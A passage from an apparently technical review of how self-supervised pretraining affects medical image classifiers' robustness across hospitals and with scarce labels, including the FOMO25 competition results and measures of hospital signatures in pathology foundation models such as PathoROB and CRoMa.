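However, ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million images and EyePACS only about 30,000. The retinal photographs used for pretraining were also used for fine-tuning, so the network saw no additional patients or cameras. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that retinal pretraining was handicapped by augmentations designed for everyday photographs. Azizi and colleagues had adapted theirs to radiographs and left out blurring, because it might erase the fine textures that reveal disease. The retinal result is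 a reason to avoid pretraining from scratch on a small medical collection. It doesn't show that 30,000 retinal images are less useful for pretraining than 30,000 everyday photographs, or that they would add nothing to a network already trained on ImageNet.

The researchers also compared explanation maps with lesions that experts had outlined, to see which parts of the retina the classifiers used. The network trained without ImageNet or self-supervision relied heavily on large, bright deposits and neglected smaller lesions. The network with self-supervised ImageNet pretraining used a wider range of lesions. Pretraining on general images can therefore help a network find medical detail.

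In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer to Medical Imaging?*, Anton, Castelli and colleagues (2022) compared encoders released by other groups. Five were trained by self-supervision on ImageNet and two on chest radiographs. Of these two, MoCo-CXR was trained on CheXpert for 20 epochs, while MIMIC-CheXpert was trained first with the labels of MIMIC-CXR and then without labels for 200 epochs. To test each encoder, the researchers embedded 20 labelled images per class from a new dataset, averaged the embeddings within each class, and assigned each remaining image to the class with the nearest average.

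The table shows the accuracy on six of the eight collections. The first column of scores is the average accuracy of the five ImageNet encoders. Random guessing would give 20% on ChestX-ray14 and EyePACS, which have five classes in this test, and 50% on the other four.

| Test collection | ImageNet encoders | MoCo-CXR | MIMIC-CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, chest | 58.3% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
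| ChestX-ray14, chest | 29.0% | 29.0% | 34.8% |
| Montgomery, chest | 65.7% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Shenzhen, chest | 75.4% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| BACH, breast tissue | 82.0% | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| EyePACS, retina | 33.8% | 27.8% | 25.7% |

Pretraining on chest radiographs clearly worsened performance on tissue and retinal images. An encoder trained on one kind of medical image therefore doesn't work well for all kinds, and a developer who needs a single encoder for several specialties would do better with one pretrained on photographs.

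Even for chest radiographs, the benefit depended on the collection. MIMIC-CheXpert did well on ChestX-ray14 and Montgomery but worse than the ImageNet encoders on Shenzhen, a Chinese tuberculosis collection whose images look different from the American ones. Anton and colleagues conclude that pretraining images need to resemble the target images closely, not just show the same body part. They suggest that the chest encoders focus on small regions, which helps if the disease is in those regions but otherwise hurts performance.

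The results for MoCo-CXR make it doubtful that unlabelled radiographs produced the gains. MoCo-CXR is the only chest encoder in the table that was not trained on medical labels at any stage, and its only advantage was on CheXpert, the collection it had trained on. MIMIC-CheXpert's better results could come from its labels, its longer training, its additional images or its architecture, since it used DenseNet-121 and the ImageNet encoders used ResNet-50. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on CheXpert, the best ImageNet encoder scored higher than MIMIC-CheXpert, 80.0% to 78.8%, though they had not tuned the training settings.

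These scores measure how easily an encoder adapts to a new source when a few local labels are available. They do not measure robustness as an external test would, because every classifier learned from labels in the same collection it was tested on. Yuan and colleagues, who tested REMEDIS as a fixed encoder, also found little advantage over ImageNet with a few local labels.

### A medical model that fell behind on external images

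Pretrained models can differ greatly even when their internal test scores are similar. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, Asare (2026) fine-tuned six networks to sort brain MRI images into four classes. The networks included DINOv2 and MedSigLIP, an encoder Google trained on medical images paired with text. On the internal test, all six had accuracies between 94.5% and 95.6%, with no statistically detectable difference between any two.

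On 1,675 images from a separately published collection, accuracy ranged from 77.6% for MedSigLIP to 95.0% for ViT-L/16, a vision transformer pretrained on everyday images. Twelve of the 15 pairs of networks now differed significantly. Medical pretraining gave no protection against the change of source, and this was not apparent from the internal test.

Asare found that 36% of the internal test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On the 773 test images without duplicates or shared patients, the networks' accuracies fell to between 90.3% and 91.7% but remained close to each other. The training data also combined several older collections, and nearly all the images without a tumour came from a single source. A network could therefore learn to recognise that source instead of the absence of a tumour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' argument implies that better pretraining does not remove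 this kind of bias from the labels.

The comparison can't settle whether medical images are worse than photographs for pretraining. Asare fine-tuned all six networks with the same protocol and ran extra checks on image resolution and preprocessing, but the networks had different architectures and had learned from different amounts of data. MedSigLIP also learned from text, which may have directed it towards features mentioned in the image descriptions. The study does show that pretraining on medical images doesn't guarantee robustness, and that studies with only internal tests, such as those of Anton and colleagues and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, could easily have missed differences that matter at a new hospital.

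### Images from the target hospital

Pretraining can improve results at a new hospital without using any of its images. REMEDIS showed this for several tasks, and Azizi and colleagues showed it on NIH radiographs after pretraining on Stanford images. It is harder to determine how much more a classifier would gain if the target hospital contributed unlabelled images.

The most striking result with images from the target hospital is Qu and Xie's gain of 26 percentage points in external accuracy on the Camelyon17 slides. REMEDIS gained 0.085 in AUC on its metastasis task without using any slides from the target hospital. The gains are on different scales, and the studies used different networks, labels and baselines, so Qu and Xie's larger figure is not evidence that using the target hospital's slides increased the gain.

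Bouaziz and Chebouba came closer to a direct test. They pretrained on two of their three collections and tested on the third, repeating this for each collection. Pretraining raised the AUC by about 0.095. However, the RSNA images originally came from NIH, so when either the RSNA or the NIH collection was the test set, the pretraining data still included images from the target hospital. Only the CheXpert test excluded the target hospital, and it had just eight cases of pneumonia.

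Shen and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from pretraining on target images, because an encoder can learn links between hospitals only from images it has seen. Images from a third hospital with similar equipment might work nearly as well. Anton and colleagues' scores are consistent with this. The MIMIC-CheXpert encoder was not pretrained on images from ChestX-ray14, Montgomery or Shenzhen, but it did better than the ImageNet encoders on ChestX-ray14 and Montgomery. It did worse than them on Shenzhen, whose images looked least like those it was pretrained on.

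A direct comparison would pretrain the same network on three sets of equal size: everyday photographs, medical images from other hospitals, and medical images that include some from the target hospital. Each network would train for the same number of steps, with augmentations suited to its images, and then learn from the same labels. None of the three sets would include the test patients. No study above holds all of these conditions constant. Azizi et al. and Srinivasan et al. matched the architecture and the self-supervised method but not the number of images, and neither study varied whether the pretraining set included images from the target hospital.

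The answer matters most to companies that sell one classifier to many hospitals. A large hospital that trains its own classifier can add its image archive to the pretraining set without labelling it. A company would need access to each customer's images and would have to validate a slightly different model at every site. It also could not use a result like the one on Camelyon17 to predict accuracy at a hospital that had contributed no images.

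## Robustness when labels are scarce

Labels may be scarce at the hospital that trains the classifier or at the new hospital that uses it. The disease may also be so rare that even a large labelled set contains only a handful of cases.

When the training hospital has few labels, many rules fit them equally well, including some that fit only by chance. A yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the disease and present in half of all images has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly matching the diagnoses of eight labelled images, either directly or in reverse. A radiograph has thousands of features, so a network trained from scratch could find dozens that work on those eight images and fail on others. With 21 labelled images, the chance of a perfect match falls to about one in a million per feature. A pretrained encoder gives the classifier fewer features to use. If signs of disease are among them,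 the classifier is more likely to learn a rule that also holds at other hospitals.

A classifier trained on 200,000 radiographs may have only 50 labelled images from a new hospital to help it adapt to a different scanner. Self-supervised pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed to adapt. REMEDIS, for example, matched its strong baseline with at most a third of the new site's labels. However, fine-tuning on a few local images can distort the encoder's features, so a linear probe may be safer.

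Pretraining is much less clearly helpful for a rare disease. If one patient in 2,000 has the disease, 100,000 labelled radiographs contain about 50 cases. An unlabelled archive may contain many more, but they are still only 0.05% of its images, so an encoder can do almost as well on the pretraining task without learning to represent the disease. It will represent the disease well only if the signs resemble something more common.

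### Accuracy with 1% of the labels

Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared eight self-supervised methods on 11 collections from MedMNIST, a standardised set of medical image datasets. They pretrained an encoder on each collection's training images without labels, then fitted a linear probe using 1%, 10% or 100% of the labels. The table uses results from the study's 2024 preprint to show how many percentage points of accuracy the probes lost when fitted with 1% of the labels instead of 100%. Each range covers five of the methods, and a negative number means the probe was more accurate with fewer labels.

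| Task | Loss, ResNet-50 | Loss, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | −0.1 to 2.9 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Pneumonia on chest radiographs | −3.1 to 0.5 | −2.2 to 9.8 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.1 to 7.8 | 0.0 to 3.7 |
| Retinal photographs | −0.9 to 4.7 | 0.6 to 9.7 |
| Skin lesions | 1.7 to 5.5 | 4.5 to 8.4 |
| Blood cells | 3.3 to 12.3 | 12.0 to 17.4 |
| Organ in a CT slice, sagittal view | 13.8 to 21.7 | 15.4 to 22.5 |

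Cutting the number of labels a hundredfold lowered scores by an average of 5.5 to 9.0 points across all 11 collections, depending on the method and network. Much of this drop comes from the three tasks that involve naming an organ in a CT slice, which is not a diagnosis. Without them, the average drop for ResNet-50 is 1.9 to 4.9 points.

A small loss does not always mean that pretraining made labels unnecessary. On breast ultrasound, two of the transformers lost nothing, although 1% of that collection is only about five images. More likely, these classifiers learned little even from all the labels, and perhaps gave nearly every image the more common diagnosis. The collections also differ greatly in size, and 1% of the colon tissue collection is still hundreds of images.

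Starting self-supervised pretraining on medical images from an ImageNet network instead of random weights raised average accuracy whatever fraction of the labels was used, and most when labels were few. Whether the ImageNet network had been trained with or without labels made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.25). With an ImageNet start, DINO was the best method when labels were scarce, but BYOL was slightly ahead when all labels were available.

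Adding unlabelled images from other collections helped only if they were similar. Pretraining on three collections of CT slices together worked better than pretraining on each separately, and about as well as starting from ImageNet. Mixing CT slices with colon tissue and chest radiographs gave no clear benefit and sometimes reduced accuracy.

All of these are internal tests. Bundele and colleagues also report "cross-dataset" tests, in which they pretrained an encoder on one collection and then fitted a new probe with labels from another, often for a different organ and type of image. These tests measure whether an encoder can be reused for another task, whereas an external test would measure whether a finished diagnostic classifier still works at another hospital.

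### Twenty-one labelled scans from India, tested in Denmark

FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI models, combined scarce labels with a large distribution shift (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*). Teams pretrained their networks on unlabelled scans and then fine-tuned them to detect infarcts, areas of brain tissue that have died from lack of blood. For fine-tuning, they had 21 labelled cases from hospitals in India, 13 with an infarct and 8 without. The organisers tested the fine-tuned networks on 320 scans from Danish hospitals, half of them with infarcts.

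They also trained two networks from scratch for comparison, one on the same 21 Indian cases and one on 80 Danish cases. The median in the table comes from the scores of all 19 submitted models.

| Classifier | Labelled cases | AUC in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 21, India | 0.579 |
| Pretrained, median of 19 | 21, India | 0.639 |
| From scratch | 80, Denmark | 0.684 |
| Pretrained, best of 19 | 21, India | 0.789 |

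The best pretrained model did much better than a network trained from scratch on nearly four times as many local cases. This is the strongest evidence so far that pretraining can make up for both scarce labels and a change of hospital. However, this model was picked for having the highest of 19 test scores, so its result may partly reflect luck. The median model scored 0.06 higher than a network trained from scratch on the same cases, but lower than the network trained on Danish cases. The pretrained models scored between 0.440 and 0.789, so how a team pretrained and fine-tuned its model mattered more than whether it pretrained at all.

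The pretrained models also had more help from Danish labels than the table shows. Before the final test, teams could submit models as often as they liked for scoring on the 80 labelled Danish scans, and the organisers received 322 submissions across the three tasks. Teams could not train on these scans but could keep the models that scored best on them. As in the REMEDIS retraining experiments, the validation labels outnumbered the training labels.

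Other design choices limit the comparison. Teams chose their own networks and fine-tuning methods, so some of the winner's advantage may have come from better fine-tuning. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that the competition could not separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. It also did not test the models on further Indian scans, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated. A pretrained model may have scored better in Denmark because it detected infarcts better everywhere.

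In the competition, longer pretraining brought no meaningful improvement, and larger networks had at most a slight advantage. Methods that combined masked reconstruction with a contrastive or similar task tended to do relatively better at classification, and those that used reconstruction alone at segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure. This fits the objectives, because reconstruction depends on local detail and contrastive learning on the whole image. But the only classification task involved infarcts, so the pattern could be specific to them.

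### Results from partner institutions

In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained a vision transformer and a convolutional network by masked reconstruction on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources. On eight classification datasets, pretraining raised the transformer's average AUC by 0.083 over training from scratch, to 0.748. The convolutional network performed worse at classification with pretraining than without it. The researchers suggest that reconstruction did not give it the whole-image features that classification requires.

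Pretraining can therefore make a classifier worse even when the medical collection is very large, and a hospital with few labels would struggle to notice. Collection size was not decisive either, since an earlier model pretrained on 148,000 CT volumes reached an average AUC of 0.749 and another pretrained on 11,000 reached 0.744. The differences between the leading models were within the margin of error. In all eight datasets, the training and test images came from the same collection, so these results show better classification but do not test robustness to a new hospital.

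The researchers also sent the pretrained models to academic and industrial partners, who trained and tested them using their own data and software. One of these experiments tested lung nodule detection, and the others tested segmentation. The pretrained models generally performed better than models trained from scratch. The gains varied between sites but were largest when there was little training data.

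This is a useful check, because the developers had no access to the partners' data and could not tune their models to it. The partners were not entirely independent, since some of their staff co-wrote the paper. They also trained on local labels before testing locally, so their results are evidence of how well a classifier adapts to a new hospital with few labels, rather than how well it performs there unchanged. Harsy and colleagues add that robustness to rare diseases has yet to be established.

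### Choosing which images to label first

A hospital with no labels could use a pretrained encoder to decide which images its specialists should label first. Yuan and colleagues tested this with budgets of 10 to 50 chest radiographs. In one of their methods, a program

1. turns every unlabelled radiograph into an embedding,
2. divides the embeddings into as many clusters as there are images to label, and
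3. selects the radiograph closest to the centre of each cluster.

One method has specialists label a varied set of images instead of many similar ones. A second selects the radiographs whose embeddings another network predicts least accurately, and a third combines the two.

Using a pretrained encoder to choose which images to label usually produced a better classifier than choosing them at random. It did so in 47 of 60 comparisons on radiographs from Guangzhou, China, and in 46 of 60 on radiographs from Pakistan. Choosing and labelling all the images at once worked about as well as labelling ten, retraining, and then choosing the next ten, so a hospital could avoid calling its specialists back after every round.

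These benefits did not depend on self-supervised medical pretraining. Among the medical encoders, only the one trained on labelled radiographs outperformed ImageNet in any comparison. REMEDIS won none of its four comparisons, and two of them clearly favoured ImageNet (one-sided *p* = 0.996 and 0.998 for the hypothesis that REMEDIS was better).

The experiments also provide little evidence about rare diseases. The Guangzhou patients were children aged one to five, and 73% of their radiographs showed pneumonia. In the Pakistani collection, 87% showed COVID-19, so ten randomly chosen images from either collection would probably include several cases. If only 1% of patients had the disease, a random choice of 50 images would contain no cases about 60% of the time. A method that found even a few cases would then be far more valuable, but a rare disease may not form its own cluster. The study had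 no external test, so it is also unclear whether choosing better images makes a classifier more robust.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as labels accumulate

On internal tests, pretraining usually helps less as the number of labels grows. In the MedMNIST benchmark, ImageNet pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared medical pretraining with DINOv2.

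The decline may be slower on external tests, because more labels from the training hospital teach the classifier about variation within that hospital but not about variation that occurs only elsewhere. In the earlier example with two measurements, ten thousand more labelled images from the training hospital would not help the classifier weight the second measurement correctly, whereas a pretrained encoder might already do so. Pretraining's advantage could therefore disappear on internal tests while part of it remains on external ones. The exception is biased labels, because more of them strengthen the shortcut and pretraining does not correct it.

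None of these studies tests the prediction directly, which would require training classifiers on several different numbers of labels and scoring each on internal and external data. The closest measurement comes from segmentation. Using the full training sets, Harsy and colleagues found that pretraining raised overlap with the correct outlines on external data by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, across seven changes of dataset or hospital. Their figures imply a slightly smaller internal gain of about 4 points. They did not repeat the comparison with fewer labels.

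Between no labels from the new hospital and all of them, REMEDIS's lead over the strong baseline grew in three tasks and shrank in three. The lead did not decline consistently, even though these labels supply the missing variation and so should reduce it faster.

FOMO25 provides only limited evidence about larger labelled sets. A separate task was to estimate a patient's age from a brain scan. The best model pretrained only on the competition's unlabelled scans was wrong by 11.0 years on average. The same team reduced the error to 6.8 years in a part of the competition that allowed any pretraining data. The organisers cite this second entry as evidence that supervised training remains highly competitive when large labelled datasets are available.

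### Why scarce cases also weaken the evidence

The conditions in which pretraining should help most are also those in which its effect is hardest to measure. A rare disease leaves few cases for testing as well as for training, and the precision of an AUC depends mainly on the smaller of the two groups of patients. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives its standard error, the typical size of the random error, as

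SE² = [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*n*₁*n*₀),

where *A* is the AUC, *n*₁ the number of patients with the disease and *n*₀ the number without it. *Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) is approximately the probability that two random diseased patients both score above the same healthy one. *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*) is approximately the probability that one diseased patient scores above two random healthy ones.

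Suppose a test set has 27 patients with the disease, as many as in the NIH validation set used by Bouaziz and Chebouba, and 2,913 without it. For an AUC of 0.80, *Q*₁ is 0.667, *Q*₂ is 0.711, and the standard error is 0.051. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.90, even though the test set contains almost 3,000 patients. On five of its six tasks, REMEDIS gained less than 0.05 on external images, and a gain of that size could easily go undetected with a test set like this one.

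Doubling the number of healthy patients would leave the standard error at 0.051, while doubling the number of diseased patients would reduce it to 0.036. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 700 diseased patients, or nearly 80,000 patients in total at the same prevalence.

Testing two classifiers on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to make errors on the same patients. If the random errors in their AUCs had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.033. The AUCs would still have to differ by about 0.064 for the difference to be statistically significant.

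The formula also leaves out variation from the choice of training images. FOMO25 used only one set of 21 cases from India, and a different 21 might have produced a different winner. The standard error of the winner's AUC, about 0.025 with 320 balanced test scans, reflects only the choice of test patients. In their segmentation experiments with few labels, Harsy and colleagues drew three random training sets of each size and used the same sets for every method. Classification studies with few labels need the same precaution, preferably with more than three draws.

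### Checking a classifier with few local labels

Scarce labels also make it hard for a hospital to test a classifier before using it. Suppose the hospital labels 50 of its own images and finds the disease in five. If the classifier detects four of the five, its estimated sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, is 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to over 99%, so the classifier could miss most cases or almost none. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, the hospital would have to label about 5,000 images to find 50 cases. It could search its written reports for likely cases instead, but these might be more obvious than the cases in routine use.

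Fine-tuning the classifier leaves fewer labelled images for testing it. If the hospital fine-tunes on all 50 images, it has none left for a fair test, and if it keeps half for testing, each half has only two or three diseased patients. Pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed to train a classifier, but not the number needed to measure how well it works.

Some checks need no local labels. One is to measure how unfamiliar each new image is, and Bundele and colleagues included such a test in their benchmark. For each class *c* in the training data, they calculated the average embedding *μ*_c. The distance of a new image *x* from that class is

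*D*(*x*, *c*) = √[ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c) ],

where *f*(*x*) is the image's embedding and *Σ* describes how embeddings normally vary around their class average. If an embedding were a single number, this would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. An image far from every class counts as unfamiliar, and the hospital could send it to a radiologist without using the classifier's answer.

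This method is better suited to catching gross errors than to judging a classifier at a new hospital. The benchmark's unfamiliar images came from other datasets or subsets, and a tissue slide sent to a chest radiograph classifier is much easier to spot than a chest radiograph from an unfamiliar scanner. A classifier may also be right about unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues showed that a classifier can work at a second hospital even when the embeddings reveal where each image came from. In that case, the method might flag every image from that hospital needlessly. It can also miss errors, because an encoder that has not learned the signs of a rare disease can represent a patient with the disease as if they were healthy, and the method would then fail to flag the image.

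The check also depends on labels at the training hospital, because it uses an average embedding for each class. A standard ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so *Σ* contains about 2.1 million distinct values. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled images, the program cannot calculate *Σ*⁻¹ unless it simplifies *Σ* or shortens the embedding.

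## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Distances between embeddings of tissue slides can reflect the hospital rather than the disease. When they do, a check that flags unfamiliar images by their distance from a class average is not useful. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, took an image of lymph node tissue containing tumour and ranked 11,000 other images by how close their embeddings were to that image's embedding. Tumour images from a second hospital were about as far away as normal images from the first image's hospital. A pathologist searching an archive with these embeddings might retrieve tissue with a similar stain but a different disease.

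The embeddings came from pathology foundation models, which are encoders pretrained on thousands to millions of slides, mostly by self-supervision. A slide is too large to process whole, so a program divides it into small square patches and the encoder embeds each one. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so the patches carry a signature of the hospital they came from.

### How well embeddings reveal the hospital

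The simplest test for a hospital signature is to train a linear probe to predict the hospital from an encoder's features. Kömen and colleagues did this for nine encoders. On Camelyon16, a public collection of lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, the probes were almost perfect. On lung cancer slides from five sources, most probes exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing.

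*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compared how well embeddings reveal the medical centre with how well they reveal the disease. The test used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. Across ten foundation models, a linear classifier identified the centre correctly for 93% to 99% of patches and the type of cancer for 69% to 83%. The comparison slightly favours the centre, because some patches contain too little distinctive tissue to identify the organ, while the stain covers every patch.

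These scores do not show that the signature is harmful, because under Shen and colleagues' theory a classifier can transfer to a second hospital despite it. Kömen and colleagues also found that the hospital was generally easier to identify from the output of newer encoders than older ones, yet the newer encoders were slightly less prone to errors caused by the signature. A more useful measure would compare the strength of the hospital signal with that of the diagnostic signal.

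### Three ways to compare disease and hospital

De Jong and colleagues proposed such a measure, the robustness index. For each patch *i*, it uses the *k* patches with the closest embeddings, called its neighbours:

*R*ₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*y*ⱼ = *y*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*c*ⱼ = *c*ᵢ).

Here *y* is the diagnosis or tissue type, *c* is the medical centre, and *j* runs over the *k* neighbours. The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The index is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis or tissue type divided by the number from the same centre. A value above 1 means that disease influences which patches are close together more than the hospital does.

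With *k* = 50, only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow2's predecessor, Virchow, both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. De Jong and colleagues say that an ideal model's index would approach infinity, but some neighbours share a hospital by chance. Because of this, an embedding that grouped patches in their dataset perfectly by cancer type and contained no trace of the hospital would score about 4.

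De Jong and the Berlin group behind the 2024 study later joined forces to build PathoROB, a public benchmark that *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. Its version of the index leaves out neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither. Grisi and colleagues write it as

*RI* = Σᵢ *SO*ᵢ / Σᵢ (*SO*ᵢ + *OS*ᵢ),

where *SO*ᵢ is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and *OS*ᵢ the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital. This index runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5.

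In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues proposed a third measure, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), which uses distances instead of counts. For each patch, a program finds the *m* nearest patches of each of these two types, however far away they are, and calculates their average distances, *d*_SO and *d*_OS. The margin is

CRoMa(*i*) = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO).

It runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that patches with the same disease from another hospital are closer than patches with a different disease from the same hospital. Grisi and colleagues used *m* = 5.

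In an invented example, a tumour patch from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 5 | 1 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

Six of the patch's neighbours share its diagnosis and eight share its hospital, so the original index is 6/8 = 0.75. PathoROB's index counts only the one tumour patch from B and the three normal patches from A, so it is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. For CRoMa with *m* = 2, suppose the two nearest tumour patches from B are at distances 0.24 and 0.36, and the two nearest normal patches from A are at 0.18 and 0.22. The averages are 0.30 and 0.20, so the margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / (0.20 + 0.30) = −0.20.

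The hospital dominates by all three measures. But what a score means depends on the index, because 0.75 on PathoROB's scale would mean that disease dominates. The number of neighbours can also differ between studies. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses the original index with 25 neighbours instead of 50.

The original index also understates differences between models, because neighbours that match in both respects count in both the numerator and the denominator. If the tumour patch had 25 such neighbours instead of five, its original index would rise from 0.75 to 26/28 = 0.93, while PathoROB's would stay at 0.25.

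A different weakness of PathoROB's index is that it ignores most patches in its lymph node dataset. It uses each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, nearly all of which match the patch in both respects. The first informative neighbour typically comes only at about rank 149. Patches with no informative neighbour among the 11 do not count, so each model's score depends on only 10% to 46% of the patches, and these patches differ between models. CRoMa includes every patch, but the two measures still rank the 20 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.95. CRoMa's main advantage is showing how scores vary between patches within one model.

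### PathoROB and the Camelyon results

PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, in four balanced datasets. Its developers tested 20 foundation models and could identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work. Every model had robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites robustness indices of 0.463 to 0.877 from PathoROB's preprint, so the hospital dominated in the weakest model and disease clearly dominated in the strongest.

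Grisi and colleagues calculated CRoMa for 20 pathology encoders on three of the datasets. The table shows their results for Camelyon, which has 20,400 patches split equally between tumour and normal tissue and between two hospitals. The accuracy columns show how often a majority vote among a patch's nearest neighbours gives the correct diagnosis or hospital. The last two columns describe the patches where the hospital dominates.

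| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Diagnosis accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median CRoMa | Patches at or below zero | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 100,000 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.19 | 17.4% | −0.14 |
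| H0-mini | 6,093 | 96.9% | 92.6% | 0.17 | 18.0% | −0.16 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 98.0% | 94.4% | 0.16 | 22.1% | −0.18 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 98.6% | 97.8% | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.05 | 31.5% | −0.15 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 |
| MUSK | 33,000 | 95.8% | 98.3% | 0.04 | 40.3% | −0.22 |
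| mSTAR | 11,765 | 97.9% | 98.4% | 0.02 | 41.8% | −0.18 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.01 | 47.0% | −0.19 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-B | over 1 million | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% | −0.36 |
| GPFM | 72,280 | 95.5% | 99.9% | −0.10 | 75.3% | −0.36 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 95.5% | 100.0% | −0.20 | 90.5% | −0.48 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 |
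| Prost40M | 2,000 | 92.6% | 99.9% | −0.32 | 92.2% | −0.64 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | none | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |

The medians range from −0.44 to 0.20. At 0.20, patches with a different diagnosis from the same hospital are 1.5 times as far away as patches with the same diagnosis from the other hospital. At −0.44, the patches with the same diagnosis from the other hospital are instead about 2.6 times as far away. For seven of the 20 pathology encoders, hospital affects distance more than diagnosis does in the typical patch.

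Diagnosis accuracy predicts this poorly. CONCH and Hibou-L both diagnose 97.1% of patches correctly from their neighbours, but one is near the top of the table and the other is at the bottom. Accuracy at identifying the hospital predicts the order much better, with a rank correlation of −0.94. How that accuracy is measured matters, because a linear probe can use a faint trace of the hospital anywhere in the embedding, while a vote among neighbours succeeds only if the hospital affects the overall distance between embeddings.

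In every pathology encoder, including Virchow2, the hospital dominates the representation of some patches. If these patches were concentrated in a rare tumour subtype, a good average could hide poor performance on that subtype. Grisi and colleagues suggest using the measure to find such groups but have not yet tested this.

DINOv2-B, which was pretrained on everyday photographs, has a higher median than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it separates tumour from normal tissue less accurately than any of them. Pretraining on photographs does not train an encoder to distinguish two laboratories' stains. Pretraining on slides can strengthen both the hospital signal and the disease signal, and in several encoders it appears to have strengthened the hospital signal more.

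This result depends on the dataset, however. On a TCGA dataset of four cancers from four centres, DINOv2-B's median is 0.01, higher than only one of the 20 pathology encoders. On oesophageal tissue its median is 0.18, higher than seven of them. The pathology encoders do better on these datasets than on Camelyon, with medians of −0.01 to 0.40 on TCGA and 0.11 to 0.58 on oesophageal tissue. Camelyon is a hard test because its two hospitals have visibly different stains.

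### When diagnosis and hospital are correlated

To test whether hospital signatures become shortcuts, Kömen and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise tumour from 30,000 labelled Camelyon16 patches. In the first of four training sets, half of each hospital's patches contained tumour. Over the next three, the share rose to 67%, 83% and then 100% at the first hospital and fell to 33%, 17% and then 0% at the second. In the test set, all the tumour patches came from the second hospital and all the normal ones from the first.

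Accuracy was above 90% after training on the balanced set but below 50% after training on the last set, and below 20% for some encoders. A classifier that used only the hospital signal would score 0% on this reversed test, so most of the probes had learned a mixture of the two signals.

The last training set is an extreme case, because a rule based on the hospital and a rule based on tumour fit its labels equally well. The set with shares of 83% and 17% is better evidence, because accuracy still dropped noticeably even though one sixth of its patches contradict the shortcut. The balanced set had shown that the embeddings contained what the probe needed to recognise tumour, so the biased labels caused the failure. Shen and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, although the test patches came from the two training hospitals, not a new one.

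BIFOLD describes an error from PathoROB in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in training.

Grisi and colleagues repeated PathoROB's version of the experiment, which uses balanced test patches. They measured what share of its above-chance accuracy each classifier lost:

*g*(*V*) = (*a*(*V*) − *a*(0)) / (*a*(0) − *π*).

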